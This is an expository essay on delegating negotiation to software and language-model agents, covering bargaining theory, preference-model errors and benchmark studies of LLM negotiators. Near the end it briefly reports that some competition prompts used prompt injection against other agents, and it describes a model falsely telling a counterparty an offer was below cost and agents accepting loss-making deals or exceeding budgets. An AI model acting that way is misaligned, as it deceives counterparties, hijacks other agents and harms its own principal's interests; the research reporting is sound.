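Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how a principal can gain from an agent tougher than itself. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he says he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would. But suppose the buyer is an agent for a board of directors that has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

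Schelling's second way to use an agent is to pick one with different incentives. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation in future accident claims. The driver gains from having an agent that doesn't share the driver's wish to settle quickly.

The piano seller, by contrast, gained because the marketplace used the false limit to calculate the price, regardless of what the buyer's agent knew or believed. Schelling's tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment and believes that nobody can undo it. Otherwise the principal gives up flexibility and gains nothing. A software agent can easily hold to a fixed limit, but the counterparty may suspect that the principal could change it with one message, or may try to bypass the agent. Schelling considers a buyer who bets a third party $5,000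 that he won't pay more than $16,000, and notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

The tactic can also prevent a sale. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller likewise commits to accepting no less than $19,000, the house doesn't sell, even though both would have accepted $18,000.

None of this requires the agent to have a false model of its principal. The board could tell its agent that the house is worth $20,000 and still forbid it to pay more than $16,000. The restriction is then part of the mandate, and the board can reconsider the restriction at a meeting. If the agent had instead recorded the wrong value, the board would not know there was anything to reconsider.

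When agents learn from experience, a principal can gain by giving its own agent a false report, even though the other side never sees a commitment. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two firms that sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 0.5 to make. Each firm tells its agent this cost, and the agents set output over many rounds, adjusting to what has worked. With honest reports, each firm's average profit is 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 0.375, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts its output in response, and the dishonest firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031. But when both firms choose their best false report, each claims a cost of 0.4, both produce more than they would with honest reports, and each firm's profit falls to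 1/50, or 0.020.

Both players can gain when both misreport their preferences. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, one player's best move is the same whatever the other does, so when both report truthfully, their agents settle into an outcome worth 2 to that player. When both misreport, that player gets almost 3, and the other player also does better.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general rule that covers these cases and the piano. The most a principal can gain by misdescribing itself to its own agent is the gap between the best result the agent would reach under any description and the result it reaches under the honest one. For the piano seller, the gap is $44.44 − $33.33, or $11.11. Honesty is the principal's best policy exactly when the gap is zero. The theorem treats the agent as a fixed rule and holds the other side's agents fixed too. An agent that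 makes the same offer whatever its principal says also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap does not prove that an agent is any good.

The gap depends on how the agent behaves as well as on the rules of the market. In Dube's example, an advertiser's agent bids whatever value the advertiser reports. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest advertiser pays exactly what the advertisement is worth and gains nothing, so it should report less. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the advertiser does best by reporting honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse for agents that learn from repeated auctions, where advertisers benefit from honest reports when the winner pays its own bid and from false reports when it pays the second-highest.

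Restrictions on an agent can also give people a reason to mislead it. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder, the best bid is $50, and a prudence rule caps bids at 40% of the reported value. If the bidder honestly reports $100, the agent can bid only $40, but reporting $125 raises the cap to $50. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that, with every model, inflating the reported value recovered surplus that an honest report left unclaimed. The bidder gets the right bid, but the agent's preference model now contains a false value, which will mislead the agent if it uses that value for anything else.

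### When both sides overstate

The piano seller's $44.44 depended on the buyer's agent telling the truth. A buyer who knows how the price is set has an incentive to understate the most they would pay. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this kind of market, where both sides submit sealed offers that determine whether they trade and at what price. Each side's best offer depends on its own limit and on what it believes about the other's.

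Suppose neither side knows the other's limit and both limits could be anything from $300 to $600. In the equilibrium they found, a seller with limit *s* asks for 175 + 2s/3 and a buyer with limit *b* offers 125 + 2b/3. The seller with a limit of $400 asks for $441.67, and a buyer who would pay up to $540 offers $485. The table shows what that seller can expect when each side either reports its true limit or follows these formulas.

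| | Buyer reports the true limit | Buyer understates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $400 | $33.33 | $19.53 |
| Seller reports $441.67 | $42.88 | $26.04 |

Whatever the buyer does, this seller is better off overstating. When both sides misreport, though, the seller gets less than when both are honest. (Not every seller does. One who would take $300 expects $84 when both misreport and $75 when both are honest, because such a seller still makes most of the sales.)

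Averaged over all possible sellers and buyers, the combined surplus falls from $50 to about $42. The piano sells only if the buyer's limit is at least $75 above the seller's, so 44% of the sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. These sales would have produced the smallest gains, so they account for only 16% of the possible surplus.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the buyer's and seller's limits are private and independent and their ranges overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can bring about every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. In the piano market, that subsidy would have to be at least $50 per negotiation, which is as much as the average surplus if every worthwhile sale happened. They also showed that the midpoint rule, with the offers above, achieves the largest expected surplus of any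 voluntary procedure for this pair of ranges.

Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine that both sides confidentially tell a coordinator their limits, and the coordinator works out the offers each would have made and carries out the result. If one side could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by changing its offer in the original negotiation, so its original offer was not its best. Every procedure is therefore equivalent to one in which both sides report honestly. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that for both sides to report honestly, each must be left so much of the surplus that some worthwhile sales don't go through.

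For the same reason, replacing the people with truthful agents is not enough. A seller can still give a truthful agent a false limit of $441.67, and the agent will report it as true.

The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose limit is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose limit is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then brings about the only worthwhile sale, and neither side can gain by lying because the price doesn't depend on what they say. The exception disappears if there is even a small chance of limits between these values.

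Private information may also explain less of the failure of real negotiations than the theorem suggests. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* examined about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale trade. The best possible result when each side's limit is private was close to the best possible result when both limits are known, but the actual negotiations fell short of both. Better bargainers, human or software, might therefore save some sales that fail for reasons other than private information.

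### Wrong weights

An agent with the right limit can still misjudge which issues matter most. Suppose a florist and a furniture restorer are negotiating how to share a van's hours and a storeroom's floor space. The florist gives the van hours a weight of 0.7 and the floor space 0.3, and the restorer's weights are the reverse. If they can't agree, both get nothing, which is worth 0 to each.

If the florist gets a share *x* of the van and *y* of the floor, the true utilities are

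florist: 0.7x + 0.3y

restorer: 0.3(1 − x) + 0.7(1 − y)

The agents settle on the division with the largest Nash product, which is the two utilities multiplied together. The restorer's agent has the right weights, but the florist's agent may not.

With correct weights on both sides, the florist gets the whole van and the restorer gets the whole floor. Each has a utility of 0.70, and the product of the two utilities is 0.49. Moving 1% of the floor to the florist would add 0.003 to the florist's utility and take 0.007 from the restorer's, so the product would fall.

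Now suppose the florist's agent has weights of 0.45 for the van and 0.55 for the floor. The van alone is then worth only 0.45 to the florist according to the model, so the florist appears to be getting a poor deal, and the Nash product compensates by adding some floor. With the whole van and a share *y* of the floor, the product is

(0.45 + 0.55y) × 0.7(1 − y)

It is largest when *y* is 1/11, or about 9%. The florist's true utility is then 0.7 + 0.3/11, or about 0.727, which is higher than with the correct model. The restorer's utility drops to 0.636.

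If the error is larger, with weights of 0.2 for the van and 0.8 for the floor, the model values the van less than the restorer does and the floor more. The agent therefore trades away the van. With none of the van and a share *y* of the floor, the product is

0.8y × (1 − 0.7y)

The product of the two utilities is largest when *y*, the florist's share of the floor, is 1/1.4, or 71%. In the model, this share is worth 0.571 to the florist, but its true worth is 0.3 × 0.714, or 0.214. The restorer gets the van and the other 29% of the floor, worth 0.50 in total. The florist loses more than two thirds of the utility available with the correct model, and the restorer is worse off too.

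| Van's weight in the florist's model | Florist gets | Florist's true utility | Restorer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | All of the van | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | All of the van, 9% of the floor | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| 0.35 | All of the van, 23% of the floor | 0.769 | 0.538 |
| Below 0.3 | 71% of the floor | 0.214 | 0.50 |

The break comes at 0.3 because that is the restorer's own weight for the van. Just above 0.3, the agent still keeps the van and gets the most floor in return for its apparent sacrifice, so the florist's utility is almost 0.786, the highest that any error produces. Just below it, the agent gives up the van and the florist's utility falls to 0.214, the lowest.

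This makes average results misleading. If the model's weight for the van has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, florists' average utility is about 0.694, barely below 0.70, but about one florist in 44 ends up without the van.

The restorer would gain from correcting a serious mistake in the preference model, unlike the employer who is happy to sign a contract that suits the candidate badly. A restorer who knows what florists need might offer the van in exchange for the floor. But the florist's agent would refuse, because in its model the van alone is worth 0.2 and the deal it already has is worth 0.571.

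A large error can also be harmless. Any weight for the van from 0.5 to 1 leads to the same division as the correct 0.7, because the agent only has to know whether to keep the van or the storeroom. If the counterparty had different priorities, the trade would reverse at a different weight, and the same error might lead to a much worse deal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves a related result about delegation. A principal can rationally hand over every decision in a sufficiently wide range only if it regards the agent's beliefs and values as aligned with its own, but it can accept more misalignment in an agent that makes only a few kinds of decision. An agent that misjudges the florist's priorities may be fine for dividing a van and a storeroom with this restorer but a poor choice for running the shop.

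### Issues the model leaves out

Leaving an issue out of the model is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the agent will trade it away for anything. Suppose the storeroom also has a refrigerated cabinet, which nobody mentioned when the florist's agent asked about priorities. The florist's true weights are 0.5 for the van, 0.1 for the floor and 0.4 for the cabinet. The restorer's are 0.3 for the van, 0.65 for the floor and 0.05 for the cabinet, which is occasionally useful for storing glue.

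With a complete model, the florist gets the van and the cabinet, for a utility of 0.90, and the restorer gets the floor, for a utility of 0.65. If the model omits the cabinet, the agent lets the restorer have it. The florist's utility then falls by 0.40, to 0.50, and the restorer's rises by 0.05, to 0.70.

This can happen even if the restorer sets no trap. An opponent model that tracks easy concessions will soon detect that the florist's agent gives way on the cabinet, and will infer that florists don't need one. The omission would have been harmless only if the restorer had wanted the florist to have the cabinet anyway.

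Facts about the principal can be missing as well as issues, as with the second snowboard in Anthropic's market.

### Why the best-looking deal disappoints

Even a model whose errors average zero will overestimate the value of the deals the agent chooses. Suppose ten fridges would each give the buyer a surplus of exactly $100, and the agent's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $20. The agent picks the fridge with the highest estimate. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen fridge has an average estimated surplus of about $131, while the buyer's actual surplus is $100.

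An agent that picks the deal its preference model rates highest will tend to overestimate that deal's value, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, it averages 0.56 standard deviations of the error for the better of two options, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

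The buyer loses nothing in this example, because all ten fridges are equally good. The danger is greater when the buyer should buy nothing. Suppose each fridge would leave the buyer $10 worse off than keeping the old one. An agent that looked at one fridge would wrongly rate it as worth buying 31% of the time, while an agent that looked at ten would make that mistake about at least one of them 97.5% of the time. An agent that collects many quotes therefore needs a more accurate model, or a wider margin above its limit, than an agent that looks at one.

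The buyer still gains from searching, but less than the agent reports. Suppose the fridges' true surpluses also vary, with a standard deviation of $20. The best-looking of ten fridges then appears to be $44 better than average but is really $22 better. A perfect model would have found one that was $31 better.

An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can correct for this by moving each one towards the average. Here it should halve each estimate's distance from the average, because errors account for half of the variance. This doesn't change which of these fridges looks best, since it halves every distance, but it does change whether the best one looks worth buying.

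The arithmetic assumes independent errors, but in an additive utility function, options partly share their errors. If the agent overrates fast delivery, it overrates every fridge that arrives tomorrow. Shared errors reduce the gap between the best-looking option and the rest, but they also push the agent towards the same kind of mistake every time.

An error in the preference model will not show up in the agent's own records. ANESIA, the agent that Bagga and colleagues built to bargain from partial rankings, adjusts its demands during negotiations using a reward calculated from its estimate of the principal's utility function. If that estimate overrates a deal, ANESIA counts the deal as a success and learns from it. In an earlier training stage, when ANESIA learns which tactics to combine, Bagga and colleagues let it use the true utility function, which no real principal could supply.

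### What simulations have measured

These examples use invented numbers and simple rules, but a simulation can test whether the same effects appear among more realistic agents. Tsimpoukis and colleagues varied how much of a principal's ranking an agent could see and measured how well it bargained. They simulated an energy cooperative whose members trade electricity. The parties agreed to buy or sell up to 3 kilowatt-hours in each period, and chose either green or conventional energy for the whole deal. With two periods there were 98 possible deals, and with four there were 4,802.

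The agent estimated a utility function from a partial ranking of deals, and the researchers compared this estimate with the true function, averaging 100 runs at each level of information. As a baseline, they used a simple counting method that gives more points to options that appear in higher-ranked deals. They concluded that their own method became accurate with very little information and performed well in negotiation.

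That second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the test produced no finished deals. To observe the agent's whole series of offers, Tsimpoukis and colleagues matched it for 180 rounds with an opponent that never accepted anything. The test shows whether the agent's offers matched the targets it would have set with full information, but not how much worse an error would make a deal. Against an opponent that accepts some offers and refuses others, only some of the agent's mistakes would affect the deal.

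Dube simulated 60,000 randomly generated games to measure how much of an agent's poor performance its principal could avoid by misdescribing itself. On average, the agent's move fell 1.64 short of the best possible move and 1.17 short of the best move the principal could steer it towards. A well-chosen false description could therefore make up most of the average shortfall. But random games are a poor guide to how often this happens in a real market, and the calculation assumes that the principal knows which false description to give.

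### Does a more accurate model give the principal a better deal?

The usual case for accuracy can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. The deals available to the agent do not depend on its model of the principal.
2. The agent chooses the available deal that its model rates highest.
3. If one model is more accurate than another, the deal it rates highest is at least as good for the principal.

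It follows that a more accurate model gives the principal a deal at least as good.

The first premise holds when the agent is shopping at posted prices or choosing among final offers. In these cases, *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people who delegate to AI agents, finds that an agent with a false model of a person, or one that pursues a rival objective such as a platform's sales, cannot do better for that person than a perfect choice from the same options. The paper treats these faults separately because an agent can have either or both. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) similarly proves that when a principal can hand a decision to a better-informed agent, making the agent's preferences more misaligned never raises the principal's payoff and sometimes lowers it.

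Neither result applies when the counterparty's behaviour or price depends on the agent's model. The piano seller's false limit changed the price of every sale, and the false cost report in Kolumbus and Nisan's market made a rival cut its output. In both cases, the first premise fails and the principal gains from the error.

The second premise fails when a joint rule settles the deal. The florist's agent supplied weights to a rule that balanced the two sides, and because those weights understated the value of the van, the florist got some extra floor. If the agent had chosen the division its model rated highest, the florist would have received all of the van and all of the floor. The premise also fails if the agent is disloyal.

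The third premise holds only for a perfect model. Raising the van's weight in the florist's model from 0.05 to 0.29 removes more than a third of the error, but the agent still gives up the van, so the deal stays the same. Raising the weight from 0.29 to 0.31 lifts the florist's utility from 0.21 to 0.78. An improvement helps only if it changes the ranking of deals the counterparty would sign. Agents don't rely on this premise if they choose questions by their effect on the negotiation, or stop asking when the largest possible regret is small enough.

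Despite these objections, an agent that is loyal, bargains as well as possible, and can keep its information private can do at least as well with a perfect model as with any other, because it can always act as if it had the other model. The strategic agent in the piano market did this when it had the correct limit of $400 but reported $466.67.

Secrecy is the condition most likely to fail. If the buyer can find out that the agent knows the seller would take $400, a demand for $466.67 is no longer convincing, and the seller might do better with an agent that was never told the lower figure. Schelling's board of directors has the same advantage, because its agent can truthfully say that it has no authority to pay more than $16,000.

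## How language models use the preferences they are given

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants can still bargain badly. Researchers can study the bargaining on its own by writing the principal's preferences into the agent's prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. If the agent then gets a poor deal, the cause can't be that it wasn't told those preferences. The agent also serves no one else in these experiments, so they test its skill and care rather than its loyalty.

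*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues collected conversations in which people divided up a set of items, and built programs that learned to do the same in English. By 2024, researchers were using the NegotiationArena platform to test general-purpose models on price negotiations, trading games and ultimatum games, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Most such studies looked at final prices and deal rates, but *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) followed negotiations turn by turn to see what agents did with what they knew.

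### Knowing what the other side wants

In one experiment, two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, car model and warranty. Each agent's prompt lists the preferences of the person it represents as critical, important or flexible. In some trials, an agent also gets a list of the other side's preferences, with advice such as never to concede something the other side values without getting something in return. The researchers drew new preferences for each trial and ran 100 trials in each condition with Qwen3-235B. A utility of 0 means the deal was no better than walking away, and 1 means the agent got everything it wanted.

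| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The seller's utility showed no sign of the gain that would be expected if the seller's agent had used its list well. It fell by 0.044, which could be chance, while the buyer's rose by 0.069. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's utility rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell slightly.

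These averages exclude failed negotiations. If each failure counts as zero, the seller's average utility falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller is informed, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that information modestly raises the two sides' combined utility, but with failures included, it falls from 0.95 to 0.87. The failure rates are unreliable, though. The same set-up with no information failed 13 times in one batch of 100 trials and 5 times in another.

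The informed agents were mostly right about what the other side wanted. Another language model read the agents' private reasoning and listed each belief about the counterparty. By the middle of the negotiation, roughly 70% of the informed agents' beliefs were correct, and one informed buyer named the seller's three highest priorities before anyone had made an offer. This accuracy is less impressive than it may seem, because their prompts listed the other side's preferences. Agents without the list also did better than chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation.

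To find out where the knowledge went, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = (1/K) Σ s × Δ

Δ is how far the agent moved its offer on a term, as a share of that term's range. In the first sum, d is 1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent believes the other side prefers. The second sum covers the K terms that matter most to the agent's principal, and s is 1 or −1, depending on which direction the principal prefers.

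Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date. The seller's agent believes the buyer wants the car soon, so it brings delivery forward by 0.2 of the range, a concession of 0.2. If the price stays the same, the seller's own gain is −0.2/2, or −0.1. If the agent also raises the price by 0.4 of its range, the own gain is (0.4 − 0.2)/2, or 0.1. A good negotiator would mostly make offers of the second type. In the experiment, the own gain on turns with a concession was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had information, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

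A concession can also be rewarded a turn later, which these numbers don't measure, but the finished contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got a price within $1,000 of what they got when the buyer conceded. Those options made up more than half of the buyer's utility and the price only 17%, so the sellers were giving up valuable options for almost nothing in return.

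Across 123 deals for a sedan, the first price anyone mentioned strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side placed on price predicted it only weakly. This correlation could have other causes, but Oh and colleagues found an effect when they set the opening price themselves. When a camera seller opened at $550 instead of $520, buyers run on three older Gemini models paid between $5 and $15 more on average. Letting the buyer name the first price lowered the average price for two of the models and raised it for the third.

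The prompts may explain part of the sellers' weakness. An agent that knows only that price is critical and the interior important can't work out how many dollars the interior is worth, just as the agent buying a fridge couldn't tell what a day's wait was worth. The prompts also stressed that making a deal was important and that any deal above the limit was better than none. Still, both sides had the same advice, and with Qwen3-235B it was the sellers who gave way. (With DeepSeek-R1 the buyers were accommodating too.)

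Cosentino and colleagues then had the agents plan each offer by writing down what they would give and what they would ask for in return. The deals came no closer to Pareto efficiency, and among informed agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's undid what the buyer had just asked for.

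### Comparing agents with the best possible play

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical solution. Comparing two models only with each other would show which did better, but not how well either could have done. A buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The prompts give both sides the payoff formulas and the amount of value each loses with every round of delay.

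The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can at every point given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it can. In this game, perfectly rational players would agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any loss from delay. But the negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, and the delay reduced the captured surplus to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. The sellers' opening offers explain some of the delay. In the equilibrium, a seller who moves first proposes a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept at once, and a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer. The models' sellers opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between 80 and 40, an amount that suits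 neither type of buyer.

A real firm might lose very little from those extra rounds, because software agents can exchange an offer in seconds. If delay loses no value, the slowest group of models did best. The companies' flagship models took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the surplus, while the oldest models took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. But the prompts specified that each round of delay would reduce a party's remaining value by between 10% and 60%, so the agents took longer than their instructions justified.

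The agents also made too little use of differences in patience. When the buyer lost 10% a round to delay and the seller lost 60%, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 91%, but the models' buyers got 71%. When the rates were swapped, making the buyer the impatient one, the buyer's equilibrium share was 13%, but the models' buyers got 40%. All nine models moved towards an even split, which is good for an impatient principal and bad for a patient one.

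An equilibrium strategy is best only against a counterparty that also follows the equilibrium. Against a model that drifts towards an even split, another strategy may work better, so departing from the equilibrium isn't always a mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by replacing the counterparty with a program whose rules they wrote. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the program chooses every price and response, and a language model only puts them into words. Because the researchers know the program's rules, they can calculate the best possible strategy against it.

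Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations over a price, and a third of these had no zone of possible agreement. The table shows some results from the negotiations where a deal was possible. The last column is the average share of the zone that the agent won, counting failures as zero.

| Agent | Deals reached | Share of the zone won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
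| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance to the limit each time | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

Doubao reached more deals than any other language model in the test. But in a negotiation like the one over the folding bicycle, with a bargaining range of $30 to $80, it would gain about $26 on average, compared with about $35 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a one-line rule.

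Zhang and colleagues also tested why each agent fell short of the best possible strategy. They reran the negotiations twice, first giving the agent the correct probabilities for the counterparty's limit, urgency and attitude, based on everything it had seen so far, and then giving it the true values. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, but the true values closed all of it. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even with the true values, so a better model of the counterparty would barely help it.

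Friendly or threatening messages also affected the agents. In some versions of the test, the program's messages gave honest hints about its attitude, and in others they revealed very little. All 13 models did worse with the hints, by up to 6% of the zone, although a rational agent should do at least as well with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages made the agents concede too much.

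All these results depend on how one program behaves, and real sellers may punish or reward different things. When the researchers replaced the invented prices with price histories of products on Amazon, the ranking of 11 models hardly changed, but the models still negotiated with the same program.

### Agreeing to a loss

The most basic preference a person can give an agent is a limit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* instructed its agents to reject any contract with a negative profit. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the flagship models never accepted such a contract, the middle tier accepted one in 0.6% of negotiations, and the oldest models did in 19.2%. In GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, one side or the other accepted a loss 36.2% of the time. When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, they agreed to three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations,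 all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

In 109 of the 138 cases the study counted, the buyer had overestimated its revenue. An agent can make this mistake by assuming that every unit will sell. Suppose a buyer orders 80 units to sell at $60 each, and demand averages 80, usually within 10 units either way. When demand is below 80, some units go unsold, and when it is above 80, the buyer runs out. On average the buyer sells about 76 units and takes in about $4,560. An agent that multiplies 80 by $60 expects $4,800. If it agrees to pay $4,700, it calculates a $100 profit for its principal, who loses about $140 on average.

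Better arithmetic doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models, including several from late 2026. In one of their games, a seller who knows its cost and a buyer who knows what the item is worth to it exchange up to six messages about a price. In 270 negotiations between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, an agent tried 13 times to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal. In 11 of those cases, the agent recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation.

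For example, one buyer agent valued the item at 41.4 and received an offer of 55. In its private explanation, it first called the deal profitable, then calculated that it would lose 13.6 and concluded that it should reject the offer. Yet it accepted, and the experiment's software blocked the trade, as it did in all 13 cases.

Sonnet 5 also made the opposite mistake. It was selling an item that had cost it 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer made a final offer of 26, which Sonnet 5 could only accept or reject. It rejected the offer, which would have earned it a profit of 3.6, and wrote that 26 was below its cost. Earlier in the negotiation it had made the same false claim about an offer of 25, while writing privately that 25 would be profitable. Such a claim can help a seller get a higher price while bargaining continues, but not after the final offer.

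Erdogan and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so these agents might have caught their mistakes with more reasoning. A principal can instead use a few lines of ordinary code to compare the price with a limit and block any deal that violates it, as the experiment's software did. Such a check is much harder to write for a contract with ten terms, because the code would need the principal's whole utility function. It also wouldn't have helped the car sellers, because their deals were all better than walking away.

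### What newer models do with exact information

The car experiment used two open-weight models that were already old by late 2026, and gave them only a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Erdogan and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can use exact information to gain more, at least in simple games. In a two-message version, one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. When the seller made the offer, telling only the seller both sides' exact limits raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, the same information did not raise the seller's average gain for nine of the ten models. This makes sense because a seller who can only accept or reject has little use for the buyer's limit.

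An agent negotiating only a price practically knows what to offer once it knows the other side's limit. Finding a good trade across several issues is harder. In another of the games, agent A holds three units of X and one of Y, and agent B holds one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95, while B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30. But B could instead offer one Y for the three X. A would still gain 80 and B's gain would rise to 120, but their combined gain would fall from 300 to 200.

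An agent that knows only that A prefers Y can't be sure A would accept this offer, but an agent that knows A's exact values can. In markets where B had more to gain from such offers, agents run on GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 of them per negotiation when given exact values, up from 0.63 when given only the ranking. B's gain rose by 11 points, measured as a percentage of the largest possible total, and A's fell by 22. Erdogan and colleagues count this as a worse outcome because the total shrank. It is worse for the two principals together, but B served its own principal better, which is what it was hired to do.

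Other models used the exact values differently. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both sides gained, because the agents found better trades.

Exact information also led some agents to ask for too much. In a sealed auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submits one price and can't change it. When agents knew everyone's exact values instead of just how those values ranked, sellers asked for more with every model, and buyers offered less with all but one. As a result, buyers' offers were often lower than sellers' asking prices. Total gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7. The same thing happened in the piano market when both sides overstated their limits, but the agents in this auction knew each other's limits exactly.

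Most of these games matched a model with copies of itself, and the researchers didn't repeat the negotiations to see how much a model's play varies by chance. The models differ too much for any general statement about whether language models use what they know. These differences also make it risky to predict a new model's behaviour from an older one's.

### Differences between models

Two agents with the same instructions can get different deals because they run on different models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that when flagship models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 38% of the surplus with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini-3-Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. The 91% may only reflect a weak seller, so it isn't enough reason for a firm to choose Qwen3-Max for buying. Against the other two companies' flagships, Qwen3-Max got about 60% as a buyer and only 27% as a seller. Gemini-3-Pro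 did best in these mixed pairings, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

Within a model family, the stronger model tends to get the better deal. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. The study nevertheless calls stated patience the strongest influence on who gets what, and attributes 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to it. However, the four factors in the calculation explained only 15% of the variation between deals, and the company that made the model wasn't one of them.

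In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary shopping. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* describes a buyer's agent in the study that tries to lower a product's price within the user's budget. Cosentino and colleagues report that the study found large gaps between models, and that some agents exceeded the budget or agreed to unreasonable deals.

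### Differences between principals

A principal can change an agent's manner by changing its instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated with each other 180,098 times, over such things as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being forceful about one's own interests).

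Agents prompted to be warm earned more overall than colder agents, mainly because they reached more deals, though they earned less per deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations ran longer and broke down more often. Warmth and dominance are separate scales, so a prompt can ask for both, but the researchers found no extra benefit from combining them.

This seems to be the opposite of what happened in the 2011 tournament, which was won by HardHeaded, an agent that conceded little. The opponents probably explain the difference, since HardHeaded's toughness rarely prevented a deal, while toughness often did in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.

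Adding friendly phrases to a prompt won't necessarily make an agent earn more. Nobody assigned the warm prompts at random, and people who write them may also be better at explaining how to trade one issue against another. Comparing only completed deals may also slightly understate how well warm agents perform. If they reach deals in difficult negotiations where colder agents would fail, those deals are probably worth less and lower their average. In Anthropic's office market, the principals' instructions about bargaining style made little detectable difference.

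The competition also rewarded tricks that don't exist in negotiations between people. Some prompts used prompt injection, which means sending the other agent text designed to override its instructions.

Imas and colleagues found that differences between people persist when agents negotiate for them, even if everyone has the same goal. In their used-car negotiations, participants earned money only from surplus. The researchers matched agents with different counterparties to separate an agent's performance from the effect of its opponents. The results still depended on who had written the agent's instructions. Who wrote them mattered as much as the information and code the agents had in common, and often more.

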